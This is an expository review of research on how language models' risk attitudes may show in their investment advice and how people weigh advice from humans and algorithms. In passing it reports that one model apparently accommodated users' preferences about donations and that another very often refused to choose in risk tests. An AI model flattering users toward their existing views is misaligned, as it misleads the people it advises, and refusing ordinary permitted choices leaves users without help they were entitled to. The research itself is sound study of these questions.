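The equity shares are estimates interpolated between neighbouring portfolios. On average, both models chose safer portfolios than the professionals did, although GPT-4o came close to them when it had no profile. Both models also avoided the extremes. Without a profile, GPT-4o never chose the riskiest portfolio, and Gemini never chose either of the two riskiest.

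Baeckström and Matkovskyy calculate that the safer portfolios grow more slowly but barely reduce long-term risk. The result about risk is harder to accept, because the calculation treats the asset classes as if they moved independently. British and international shares tend to fall together, so the calculation understates the risk of the portfolios that hold the most shares.

The models' caution could come from their estimates of the clients' willingness to take risk. They rated it between 2.6 and 2.8 out of 5 on average, while the professionals rated it 3.15. But the models tended to give lower ratings to the clients whom the professionals rated higher, so the models may have reversed the scale. If so, their ratings put the clients' willingness to take risk slightly above the professionals' rating, and their caution must have another cause. The timing also matters, because the professionals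 answered in late 2019 and early 2020, when bonds paid very little.

In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that AI advice adds to the risks private investors run. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000, varying the investor's age and appetite for risk, and compared the answers with a low-cost global share fund. More than 93% of the equity investment was in American companies, compared with 59% in the fund. Over half of the money went into individual shares or actively managed funds. Up to 28% went into the three shares that investors had traded most in the previous three months, compared with 9% in the fund. The recommended investments also cost more to own.

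The studies measure different kinds of risk. Baeckström and Matkovskyy look at how much of a portfolio is in risky assets, and their advisers could choose only from diversified portfolios. Winder and colleagues look at concentration, trend-chasing and cost, and their benchmark fund is entirely in shares. A portfolio with 60% in government bonds and 40% in four American technology companies would seem cautious if judged by its share of risky assets, but reckless if judged by its concentration. Similarly, Copilot put over 46% of the money into government bonds for investors who did not want to take many risks, and Winder and colleagues' method counted that as greater concentration in one sector.

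The proportion of risky assets in a portfolio is a better guide to risk attitude than the choice of particular stocks. Someone who buys whichever stocks are popular may like risk, or may not realise how much she is taking. A model that favours well-known American companies may do so because its training text mentions them so often, as Winder and colleagues propose.

Their models are also several generations old. The main results come from 2023 and include GPT-3.5. A later check found similar problems in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but newer models have since replaced those too. In the simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues, GPT-5.2 mostly recommended diversified funds. Savers who held individual shares, or assets such as gold and cryptocurrency, typically had only 2 or 3% of their wealth in them.

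The difference may partly reflect how the question was worded. Winder and colleagues asked for a table of named investments with their ticker symbols, the codes that identify them on an exchange, which may have led ChatGPT to list individual companies. When they added a sentence asking it to avoid poor diversification and active management, ChatGPT recommended far fewer actively managed investments and no longer chased trends more than the benchmark fund did.

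### Advisers who recommend what they own

None of these studies compares a model's advice with what the same model would choose for itself. Baeckström and Matkovskyy make that comparison for their human advisers, who reported their own investments and those of their real clients. For every ten extra percentage points of their own portfolios that advisers held in shares, their clients held about one and a half points more. That would put expression near 0.15 if the advisers' influence explained the whole link, but it probably doesn't, since clients may pick advisers who already think as they do.

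Every adviser saw the same ten fictional clients, which avoids that problem. The link between advisers' own portfolios and their recommendations was weaker for these clients, and there was no clear link among the safer portfolios. Advisers whose own portfolios were one standard deviation riskier than average had 31% higher odds of recommending one of the two riskiest portfolios and 49% higher odds of recommending the riskiest. With real clients, the resemblance between advisers' and clients' shareholdings was weaker for older and more experienced advisers. If models worked the same way, differences in their risk attitudes would show mostly in advice to clients for whom a very risky portfolio was already a possibility.

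Gemini 2 Flash-Lite did something similar when the prompt gave it a human adviser's profile. The riskier the portfolio in the profile, the riskier its recommendations, despite an instruction to disregard any bias from its personal background. GPT-4o showed no such link. Baeckström and Matkovskyy stress that Gemini's bias disappeared when they removed the profile, but this is to be expected, since the model then had no adviser's portfolio to copy. The result shows that an attitude supplied in a prompt can affect the advice, but not whether a model's default attitude does.

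Assigned characters also change how models describe themselves as investors. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that GPT came across as moderately aggressive by default and Llama as more cautious. GPT, Llama and Gemini all shifted, by different amounts, when given a character with a particular age, wealth, experience or risk level. Gemini's advice also followed the profile it was given, so such a character could change an assistant's advice as well as its apparent attitude.

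### What lets a model's attitude into its advice

A client's stated willingness to take risk leaves little room for a model's own risk attitude to affect its advice. Two models recommended no stocks at all to clients who answered 0 out of 10, and stated willingness also had a large effect across the rest of the scale. When Bakshi and colleagues varied the answer from 0 to 10 for the same 100 households, the recommended share of stocks rose by 5 to 8 percentage points per step, depending on the model, and was 48 to 72 points higher at 10 than at 0. They also cite work by Rumpf and others in which a model's advice responded about three times as strongly to stated risk tolerance as human advisers' advice did.

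Advice that follows the client's answer this closely can still be unsuitable. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that models' recommendations depend almost entirely on the client's willingness to take risk, and hardly at all on her capacity for it, which includes her income, how long she can invest and how soon she may need the money. A client who calls herself adventurous but needs her savings next year could get a portfolio that is too risky for her circumstances.

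The client's answer is also unreliable. When a US survey asked people the same risk question two years apart, 41% changed their answer. After Bakshi and colleagues warned the models about this, some gave steadier advice, but they relied more on the client's age and moved cautious clients towards a middling portfolio. The recommended share of stocks for clients unwilling to take any risk rose from 4% to 22%. A model's own attitude to risk could show in its advice when it gives the client's answer less weight. But the middling portfolio may equally come from a financial industry rule of thumb, and the audit cannot show which explanation is right.

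Asking the client to check her answer worked better. In a scripted test, a single clarifying question cut the average change in advice from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client corrected a mistaken answer. The models still responded to a real change when she confirmed it. Advice should therefore depend less on an assistant's own risk attitudes if the assistant asks before advising.

The kind of question also affects health advice. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) gave 41 models 19 mental health cases, presenting the user as a clinician, a caregiver or the person concerned, and had 29 models rate the possible treatments. The models largely recommended treatments they rated well, but when the user asked about one type of treatment, they more often suggested starting with options they had rated negatively, usually with conditions attached. The models' own judgements did reach their advice here. However,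 a model could judge which treatments are good without having any particular attitude to risk.

A narrow question about money could have a similar effect. Someone who asks which technology shares to buy has already largely decided how much risk to take, and even a cautious model may list some. If she asks what to do with her savings, the model has to choose the level of risk itself.

How the user describes the odds may also change the advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models on high-stakes decisions described in terms of either gains or losses, and reports that the framing affected their advice. The models also rated the risk of each decision from 1 to 5, which could help separate how risky a model believes a decision is from its attitude toward that risk.

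Most of this evidence comes from single replies, although people often question an assistant's answer or mention a preference they had left out. Choukhmane and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this limitation. If models accommodate users about risk, as ChatGPT-5.5 seems to have done about donations, a longer conversation would bring the advice closer to what the user already favoured, and two models with different attitudes would give her more similar advice. That would reduce expression, but it could also strengthen her initial inclination.

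Disclaimers change the risk attitude expressed in a model's advice less than they might seem to. About 95% of the answers that Winder and colleagues collected included one, often advising the user to do her own research or consult a professional, but the same answers recommended particular investments in fairly assertive language. A warning at the end doesn't change the recommended level of risk, although it may affect how closely the client follows the recommendation. Hedging can have more effect if the model doesn't recommend anything definite. In *Curbside Chatbots*, many models gave clinicians something like a professional consultation but gave lay users hedged, simplified advice, so the same model may express its views more fully to an expert than to a patient.

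A model's risk attitude can't affect its advice if it refuses to give any. Claude Opus 5.5 very often refused to choose in the tests by Mikaelson and colleagues, but refusals seem rare when people ask for a portfolio. Bakshi and colleagues sent 77,014 requests to seven models, including two from the Claude 5.5 family, and got only four replies they could not read as a recommendation.

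## How people weigh advice: source, confidence and wording

Someone who has read an assistant's recommendation may adopt it, ignore it or settle somewhere in between. Psychologists measure where people settle with an experiment called the judge-adviser system. A participant (the judge) answers a question, sees an adviser's answer to the same question, and then answers again. The weight on advice is the share of the distance to the advice that she moves:

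weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a saver plans to put 40% of her money in shares, reads a recommendation of 70%, and settles on 52%. She has moved 12 points out of a possible 30, so her weight on advice is 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it.

Pass-through compares people who received different advice, so it can miss a shift in their average choice. Suppose a client would have chosen to hold 55% in shares and gives all advice a weight of 0.4. She ends up with 49% after advice to hold 40%, and 61% after advice to hold 70%. The 30-point difference in advice produces a 12-point difference in holdings, so pass-through is also 0.4. If she gave cautious advice a weight of 0.6 and bold advice a weight of 0.2, she would end up with 46% or 58%. Pass-through would still be 0.4, but the average of the two outcomes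 would fall from 55% to 52%. Researchers can detect this shift only if they know what people would have chosen without advice.

The formula breaks down when the advice matches the first answer, because the distance between them is then zero. People also sometimes move away from the advice or overshoot it, and researchers usually score these answers as 0 and 1 respectively. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pool 129 datasets in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* and point out that scoring moves away from the advice as 0 makes people look more receptive than they are. The method also requires everyone to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. Many people who ask a chatbot what to do with their savings have no figure in mind, and they may be easier to influence than someone who has just written one down.

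### Why people move less than halfway

The average of two independent guesses is usually more accurate than either guess, because some of the errors cancel. Someone whose adviser is about as accurate as she is should therefore move roughly halfway toward the advice, but most people move less.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 undergraduates for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then each saw another student's guess and could revise their own, with a small bonus for accurate final answers. On average, they gave the advice a weight of 0.27, although the advisers' guesses were slightly better than their own. These small revisions still cut the average error from 56 years to 45.

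Earlier experiments found similar results. In *Taking Advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) observed shifts of 20 to 30% towards the advice, and in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people discount advice relative to their own opinion. Bailey and colleagues pooled studies with 17,296 participants and found an average weight on advice of 0.39. The true figure may be lower, since their checks suggest that some studies with low weights were never published.

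Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own answer but not for the adviser's. The better-informed half of the students, who presumably had more reasons of their own, gave the advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the rest. He doubts that people discount advice just because they dislike changing their answer, since the students worked in private and had nobody to justify themselves to. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes the discounting to confidence in one's first answer combined with little trust in the advice.

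People also take advice for reasons other than accuracy. Harvey and Fischer found that even experienced participants took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. Experienced participants also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements, which would let them share the responsibility for a mistake. Someone deciding how to invest a pension has the same motive to rely on an adviser.

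These experiments mostly concern questions of fact, whereas how much risk to take is partly a matter of taste. When participants had no information about the adviser's quality, Bailey and colleagues found a weight on advice of 0.35 for questions with a definite answer and 0.55 for subjective or uncertain ones. The higher figure may not mean that people are easily swayed on risk, because the subjective group combines ratings of services with forecasts of share prices, which turn out right or wrong. Bailey and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people took more advice on a hard factual question than on a matter of personal taste.

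Moving less than halfway towards the advice may not be a mistake when the question is how much risk to take. An adviser may forecast returns better than the client can, but the client knows best how much a loss would trouble her. Ideally, she would adopt the adviser's forecast and keep her own risk attitude. A recommendation to put 70% in shares makes that difficult, because the number reflects both the adviser's forecast and the adviser's risk attitude, and moving towards it brings her closer to both.

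### Advice that is far from the first answer

Assistants with different risk attitudes will often give recommendations that differ in how far they are from the client's initial answer. A bold recommendation is far from a timid client's initial answer, and how much it influences her decision depends partly on whether she gives it less weight for that reason.

Yaniv tested this with 48 people and advice at three distances:

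| Judge | Near advice (24 years away on average) | Intermediate (50 years) | Far (94 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better informed | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Less informed | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The better-informed participants gave advice far from their own guesses about half the weight they gave advice close to them, while the others showed no clear pattern. In a further experiment, Yaniv created the advice by adding a fixed number of years to each person's guess or subtracting it. Both groups then gave less weight to more distant advice, though the decline was less steep.

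Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, found something different with advice from a machine. In their experiment, 89 people estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a display, received a recommendation, answered again and then saw the correct answer. Each person did this enough times to be analysed individually. The most common pattern was to move the estimate the same fraction of the way towards the recommendation, however far away it was. The title overstates how common this was, since the pattern fitted only 36 of the 89 people best both at the start and at the end. But nobody consistently gave distant advice less weight. The possible answers covered a narrow range, so even the most distant recommendation may not have seemed absurd.

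Very different behaviour can also produce the same average weight. If 40% of people adopt the advice completely and 60% ignore it, the average is 0.4, the same as if everyone moved 40% of the way. The effect on average risk-taking would also be the same, but in the first case the people who adopt the advice take on all of the risk the adviser recommends. Love and colleagues cite work by Soll and Larrick that found weights clustered at 0, 0.5 and 1.

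Assistants often suggest a direction instead of a number, for example that a client could take more risk. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied this kind of advice in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. They showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. On average, they moved 7 percentage points towards the recommendation. They moved furthest when it contradicted a strong opinion and hardly at all when it confirmed one. After an "over 21" recommendation, the average change was close to zero for estimates already above about 62%.

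If people respond to advice about risk in the same way, a general suggestion and a specific number would affect a population differently. Advice to hold "a good share" of savings in equities would lead cautious savers to hold more and leave adventurous savers' holdings unchanged, while advice to hold 65% would also lead adventurous savers to hold less.

### Human and algorithmic advisers

The best-known experiments on attitudes to algorithms seem to contradict each other. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with almost 2,400 participants. In the first, people used information from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some participants watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw how each compared with the actual result. Everyone then chose whether to rely on the model's predictions or their own for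 ten more students, earning a dollar for each accurate prediction. People who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform them.

The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake. This is narrower than a general dislike of algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that the participants who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose a human.

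Logg and colleagues tested whether people weigh identical advice differently when only its label changes. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The average weight on advice was 0.45 when the estimate was labeled as the algorithm's and 0.30 when it was labeled as other people's. Participants also preferred algorithms when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction. The preference weakened when participants chose between the algorithm's answer and their own, and among professional forecasters.

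The findings on algorithm "aversion" and "appreciation" conflict less than their names suggest, because the studies tested different things. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes to hand over a whole series of predictions to it. Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved towards a single piece of advice from an algorithm they had never seen fail.

In other experiments, people have not always favoured advice labelled as coming from an algorithm. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* cites research in which people adjusted less towards the same information when it had a statistical label than when it had a human one. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites a field study by Luo and colleagues in which a chatbot sold as well as a professional, but purchases fell when it disclosed that it was a machine. Results may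 vary because a label mainly sets people's expectations of how good the advice will be, and people may expect an algorithm to be good at estimating weights but poor at judging jokes. Bailey and colleagues found that people gave a weight of 0.48 to advisers whose description suggested good advice and 0.32 to those whose description suggested poor advice. They found no separate effect of the advice's actual accuracy.

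Investment studies also show mixed results. In five experiments with 3,828 people, Niszczota and Kaszás (2020, *Robo-investment aversion*) found a moderate overall preference for human fund managers, of about 0.4 standard deviations. Much of this preference came from opinions about what an algorithm should be allowed to do. In the first experiment, for example, participants rated how acceptable it was for a manager to exclude controversial companies from a portfolio, giving an average of 2.95 out of 5 for a human and 2.64 for an algorithm. When participants could earn a bonus by picking the more accurate adviser, they showed no general preference for humans, but they were still less willing to use the algorithm for controversial companies. The preference for humans returned in the last experiment, in which participants learned that the humans and the algorithm had performed about equally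 well.

Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, found that people initially preferred an algorithmic financial adviser to a human one. In a second experiment, 294 people used an AI adviser over three rounds. A single error sharply reduced their trust, and an explanation restored it, in some cases to above its original level. Participants with more financial knowledge reacted more strongly to both the error and the explanation. Han and Ko asked participants about their trust in the adviser and their intention to rely on it. Love and colleagues cite several studies in which such answers did not match what people later did, so the size of the effect on real portfolios is uncertain.

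In Love and colleagues' experiment, people gave the machine's recommendations a weight of 0.57 while these were accurate, 0.32 after they became unreliable, and 0.46 once they were accurate again. A rough calculation from the average errors, assuming that the person's and the machine's errors were independent, puts the best weights at about 0.95, 0.25 and 0.95. By this estimate, people relied on the machine far too little when it was accurate and slightly too much when it was unreliable.

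The human or AI label matters when comparing an assistant with a bank employee or a friend, but it matters less when comparing a cautious assistant with a bold one, since both are AI. If people gave all AI advice a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.45, the gap between the cautious assistant's clients and the bold one's would shrink by only a third.

### Steady advice and exploratory advice

People might also give more weight to an adviser whose willingness to try unknown options matches their own. Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, tested this with a multi-armed bandit task in which 587 participants chose among ten boxes 70 times per round. Each box had its own average payoff, which people could learn only by trying it, so they had to decide when to stop searching and stay with a box that paid well.

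After three rounds alone, most participants played three more with advice from an algorithm. For each box, the algorithm kept an estimate of the average payoff, μ, and of its own uncertainty about that average, σ. It then recommended the box with the highest score:

score = μ + φσ

A high value of φ makes the algorithm favour boxes it knows little about. The researchers used three values and chose the highest and lowest so that the algorithm, playing alone, would earn the same average payoff with either.

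| Advice | Choices that matched the advice, out of 70 | Switches between boxes | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.3 | 58.9 |
| Least exploratory (φ = 0.4) | 57 | 14.6 | 60.4 |
| Balanced (φ = 1.4) | 54 | 16.7 | 60.8 |
| Most exploratory (φ = 3.3) | 35 | 26.0 | 60.0 |

People followed the most exploratory algorithm much less than the others. They were more likely to follow an algorithm if it explored less than they did than if it explored more, and an algorithm's similarity to them did not make them more likely to follow it. Bao and colleagues suggest that people took steady recommendations as a sign of expertise.

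The number of matches exaggerates the difference in influence, because an algorithm with a low φ mostly recommends the box that has paid best so far, which many people would have chosen anyway. The number of switches is a better guide because it can be compared with the number among people who had no advice. The least exploratory algorithm reduced switching by 7.7 per round, while the most exploratory one increased it by 3.7, an increase small enough to be due to chance. This still suggests that the steadier advice had a stronger effect, though one algorithm's advice may have differed more than the other's from what people would have done alone.

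The experiment suggests that people prefer advice that stays the same, whatever its level of risk, so it doesn't show that they prefer cautious advisers. An assistant that recommends 70% in shares every month is just as steady as one that recommends 40%. Choosing boxes also differs from investing, because trying an unfamiliar box provides information that improves later choices, whereas holding more shares mostly provides a higher expected return and a wider spread of outcomes. Similarity may also matter more for investments than it did for boxes. Bao and colleagues cite work by Capponi and others in which clients were especially willing to follow an automated adviser that adapted to their risk profile.

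### Sounding sure and recommending risk

*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reviews earlier experiments in which people discounted advice less when the adviser expressed it confidently, and more when they felt sure of their own answer. Confidence is a useful clue for a client who knows nothing else about the adviser, because people who are sure tend to be right more often than people who are guessing. But it misleads her if the adviser sounds equally sure of everything.

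Language models can sound sure when they are wrong, and people then rely on them too much, in more than one language (*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, 2025). Models also give reasons, unlike the advisers in most judge-adviser experiments. Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they cannot see the thinking behind it. If so, they should give more weight to an assistant's advice when it comes with written reasons than when it is a bare number.

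*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people used a model's answers to factual questions. Participants relied more on answers that included supporting details, whether the answers were right or wrong. Details also make an answer longer, and a long answer may seem better informed simply because of its length. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

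A recommendation about risk has no correct answer to check, so a client has less chance of noticing an inconsistency. She also has to keep two things apart that are easy to confuse, how sure the adviser sounds and how much risk the adviser recommends. Any combination is possible, as these invented replies show:

| | Sure | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | "Put 40% in shares. That is the right level for you." | "Something like 40% in shares might suit you, though it's hard to say." |
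| Bold | "Put 70% in shares. That is the right level for you." | "Something like 70% in shares might suit you, though it's hard to say." |

A confident tone should move people further towards the advice they receive, whether that advice is bold or cautious. Suppose it raises the weight a client gives to advice from 0.3 to 0.5. If she would have put 55% in shares on her own, she then puts in 62.5% instead of 59.5% after bold advice, and 47.5% instead of 50.5% after cautious advice.

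If a bold model also sounded surer than a cautious one, researchers comparing the two could mistake an effect of tone for an effect of risk attitude. They can avoid this by presenting advice at each level of risk in each tone. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses a similar design for an aircraft recognition task, in which either an AI or a human analyst expresses high or low confidence. When models write their replies freely, a scale of hedging could help researchers measure how confident the replies sound. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected people's ratings of how much confidence phrases such as "probably" and "might" convey, and built a tool that turns hedges into confidence scores.

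Confidence in a forecast can also make an adviser recommend more risk without any difference in risk attitude. In the standard textbook model of investment, the best proportion to hold in shares is approximately

share = expected extra return over a safe asset / (γ × variance of returns)

where γ is again the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Take an adviser with a γ of 3 who expects shares to return 4 percentage points more than a safe asset, with a standard deviation of 18%. The formula gives 0.04 / (3 × 0.0324), or 41% in shares. If the same adviser were surer of the forecast and put the standard deviation at 15%, the answer would be 59%. That is almost what an adviser with a γ of 2 and the original forecast would recommend, 62%. A client who sees only the final figure cannot tell whether her adviser is bolder or just more certain.

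Conversation may strengthen or weaken the effect of an assistant's confidence. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that earlier work mostly used fixed formats, such as a yes-or-no signal or a short written explanation. An open conversation gives people more evidence of how competent an assistant is, but it also allows for rhetoric, emotional language and appeals to authority. A client can ask why 70% is right for her, and a fluent reply may persuade her even if its reasons are poor.

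### Frames and warnings

An adviser can influence a decision without recommending anything. Suppose a failed investment platform has frozen £9,000 of a client's savings. She can accept a settlement of £3,000, or she can go to court, where she has a one-in-three chance of recovering everything and will otherwise get nothing. Both options are worth £3,000 on average. An assistant could truthfully tell her that settling secures £3,000, while going to court may secure nothing. It could also truthfully tell her that settling means a certain loss of £6,000, while going to court offers a one-in-three chance of losing nothing.

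People tend to choose the sure option when a choice is described in terms of gains and the gamble when it is described in terms of losses. Psychologists call these descriptions gain and loss frames. If a cautious model tended to describe choices as gains and a bold one as losses, their users could take different risks even though neither model had recommended anything. The weight on advice could not measure this effect because its formula needs a recommended figure.

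In a typical framing experiment, the researcher writes both descriptions, so the result shows how framing can affect decisions but not which frame an assistant would choose. Testing that would mean asking models with different risk attitudes to explain the same choice, checking that they had the odds right, and giving their explanations to people who then decide. The client's own wording could also affect the result. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* reported that models' advice depends on whether the question describes gains or losses, so a client who writes about what she has lost may get an answer shaped by her own framing.

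The time period an adviser chooses can have a similar effect. If continuously compounded returns on shares average 5% a year with a standard deviation of 18%, and each year is independent of the last, the chance of a loss is about 39% over one year and 11% over twenty. An assistant that gives only the one-year figure to someone saving for twenty years makes shares look riskier than they are for her purpose, even though the figure is correct.

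Specific warnings can change how people use AI output. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* cites work by DosSantos DiSorbo and others (2025) in which warnings and endorsements helped people decide how to adjust an AI's forecasts for unusual cases. Such warnings tell people which forecasts to doubt. Winder and colleagues found that the usual disclaimer on financial advice appears on nearly every answer, so it does not help people tell which advice to doubt.

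Disclaimers could affect risk-taking in two ways. "This is not professional advice" might make the client give less weight to any recommendation. If her weight fell from 0.4 to 0.2, she would hold 52% in shares after cautious advice and 58% after bold advice, instead of 49% and 61%, so the gap between the two assistants' clients would halve. "The value of investments can fall" might instead make shares seem more dangerous, whichever assistant she used. If that lowered her holding by 3 points, she would hold 46% or 58%, and the gap would remain at 12 points. Testing a disclaimer with only one level of advice would not distinguish these effects.

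### Cautious and bold advice

Most judge-adviser experiments ask people to estimate dates, prices or the weights of objects, where a higher answer is no riskier than a lower one. They therefore provide no direct evidence that people weigh bold advice differently from cautious advice. If people gave both kinds a weight of about 0.4, two assistants whose recommendations differed by 30 points would leave similar clients about 12 points apart.

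That prediction changes if the client's first answer is much closer to one recommendation than to the other. Suppose she would have put 30% in shares, so that cautious advice to hold 40% is near her own view and bold advice to hold 70% is far from it. If she gave near advice a weight of 0.33 and far advice 0.17, as Yaniv's better-informed participants did, she would hold 33% after the cautious advice and 37% after the bold advice, and pass-through would be only 0.12. With the less-informed participants' weights of 0.44 and 0.49, she would hold 34% or 50%, and pass-through would be 0.51. Weights from a history quiz may not apply to savings, but the calculation suggests that a bold assistant would most affect timid clients who know little about investing. Those clients may also be the least able to judge whether the advice suits them.

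The assistants' effects may also change with experience. Bold advice leads to larger losses when markets fall, and a client may see a loss as the adviser's mistake, even if the risk was reasonable when she took it. The experiments on errors suggest that she would then give the next recommendation less weight. A client with the cautious assistant could become equally dissatisfied in a boom, but only if she noticed the gains she had missed.

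Suppose that clients who would have chosen to hold 55% in shares give each assistant's advice a weight of 0.57, as Love and colleagues' participants did while the machine was accurate. They would hold about 46% after cautious advice and 64% after bold advice, an average of 55%. If a market fall then reduced the weight on the bold advice to 0.32, clients of the bold assistant would hold about 60% when they next decided, and the overall average would drop to 53%. Advice that was evenly balanced between caution and boldness would therefore make clients slightly more cautious. Han and Ko's results suggest that the bold assistant could regain much of its influence if it explained the loss well.

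## How risk attitudes pass between people

Laboratory experiments on risk contagion and the records of financial advisers and their clients both provide a human baseline for judging the influence of AI assistants. In the experiments, people watch someone else's choices but receive no advice.

### Watching someone else gamble

In *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity* (Pan, Mi and colleagues, 2026), 40 participants at Peking University chose repeatedly between a sure sum and a gamble. On each trial they received some money, say 40 yuan, and could either keep part of it, say 20, or gamble on keeping all or none of it. A pie chart showed the odds. After making 30 choices alone, they watched another person make similar choices and predicted some of that person's decisions for a bonus. In between, they made more choices of their own. They then repeated the procedure with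 a different person. One of the two people was cautious and took about 25% of the gambles, while the other was bold and took about 75%. Half the participants saw the cautious person first.

Both people were in fact simulations, introduced with photographs taken from behind. The researchers told participants that these people knew no more about the task than they did, so participants had no reason to think that the bold person knew more about the odds. Nobody saw how any gamble turned out, so participants could not see whether taking risks led to better results.

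To estimate risk attitudes from the choices, Pan and colleagues assumed that people value each option at

U = p · r^α

where r is the amount of money, p is the probability of getting it, and α represents the person's risk attitude. An α of 1 means risk-neutral, a lower α means risk-averse and a higher α means risk-seeking. The simulated cautious person had an α of 0.68 and the bold one an α of 1.87. With an even chance of keeping 40 yuan, the cautious person values the gamble at 0.5 × 40^0.68 = 6.1 and a sure 20 yuan at 20^0.68 = 7.7, and so prefers the sure sum. For the bold person, the gamble is worth 495 and the sure sum 271. Their certainty equivalents for this gamble are 14.4 and 27.6 yuan.

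People do not always choose the option they value more, so the researchers also estimated how consistent each participant was:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s[U(gamble) − U(sure)]))

A participant with a large s nearly always picks the option with the higher value, and one with an s of 0 picks at random. For each participant, the researchers found the α and s that made the choices most probable, separately for choices made before and after watching someone. They measured contagion as the change in α.

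Participants shifted towards both the cautious person (effect size, Cohen's d = 0.99) and the bold one (d = 0.69). Cohen's d is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts, so it measures how consistently participants moved, not how far. If the shifts followed a normal distribution, about 84% of participants moved towards the cautious person and 75% towards the bold one.

Participants shifted more when they started further from the cautious person, by an extra 0.45 for each unit of α between them. For the bold person, the extra shift was 0.07 per unit, which is indistinguishable from zero.

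### Why caution seemed more contagious

The wording of the sure option also mattered. Some participants read that they could keep 20 of their 40 yuan, and others that they would lose 20. Those who read about losses gambled more from the start and later shifted much more towards the cautious person than towards the bold one. Among those who read about gains, the two shifts were about equal.

When Pan and colleagues divided each shift by how far the participant could have moved, the cautious person had more influence in both groups. Without this adjustment, that person might seem to have more influence only when people are thinking about losses, because participants in the loss group started further from them and had more room to move.

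Dividing the shift by distance could itself create an asymmetry. The bold person's α is 0.87 above neutral and the cautious person's is 0.32 below it, so the same shift is a smaller fraction of the distance to the bold person. However, the researchers found the same pattern when they used the proportion of gambles taken instead of α, and on that scale the two people are about equally far from the middle.

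The experiment had no group that made the same choices without watching anyone. If people grow more cautious as they repeat the task, that would have increased the shifts towards the cautious person and reduced the shifts towards the bold one. But an effect that was equal for everyone would not explain why distance mattered for only one of the two people.

The asymmetry also appeared in a preregistered replication with 61 new participants, who watched the recorded choices of two real people. The effect of distance was 0.43 for the cautious person and 0.12 for the bold one. After each block, participants said whether they had been choosing, observing or predicting, and 99.4% of their answers were right, so they had not simply confused their own choices with their predictions.

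A similar pattern appears in choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. In *Contagion of Temporal Discounting Value Preferences in Neurotypical and Autistic Adults*, people's preferences shifted towards those of a more patient person in two samples, but towards those of a more impulsive person in only one.

Caution may lose this advantage when the odds are unknown. In a parallel experiment, Pan and colleagues hid part of the pie chart behind a grey mask. The 56 participants, and 62 more in a replication, shifted their attitudes to unknown odds towards those of other people, whether cautious or bold. There was no clear difference between the two effects, although a small difference is possible. Savers never know the true odds on shares, so a bold example might influence them as much as a cautious one.

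### Changed attitude, imitation or inference

Pan and colleagues adapted their task from an experiment that Shinsuke Suzuki, John O'Doherty and colleagues published in 2016. According to Caltech, their university, 24 volunteers chose between a sure $10 and a gamble that could pay more, observed a peer's choices and predicted what the peer would do. They gambled more after watching a peer who took risks. Brain scans showed that activity in the caudate nucleus rose with the riskiness of a gamble and also changed after the volunteers watched the peer. The researchers concluded that watching others changes how the brain processes risk as well as what people choose.

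However, people's choices can shift without their risk attitudes changing. Someone may imitate another person because choosing the same thing is reassuring, or because she infers that the other person knows something she doesn't. Pan and colleagues made inference about the odds unlikely by displaying the odds and telling participants that nobody had extra knowledge, but participants might still have taken the other person's choices as a hint about how sensible people play.

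Estimates of α cannot distinguish imitation from a changed attitude to risk. Suppose a participant would gamble on 40% of trials if left to herself, but on one trial in five she chooses what the other person would choose. If the bold person gambles on 75% of trials and the cautious person on 25%, she gambles on 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 75% = 47% of trials after watching the bold person and 37% after watching the cautious one. Her estimated α would change both times, although her preference had not.

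Seon and Chung (2025), in *Policy shaping based on the learned preferences of others*, compared these possibilities directly. Their 43 participants learned to predict the choices of a cautious partner and a bold one, and then made choices of their own. On some trials, they believed one of the partners would later see what they chose. They gambled less when it was the cautious partner and slightly more when it was the bold one, though the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The best-fitting model was one in which people mix their own tendencies with what they think the partner would do, as in the example above. Models in which the person's own preference changed, or in which an option gained value because the partner would choose it, fitted less well.

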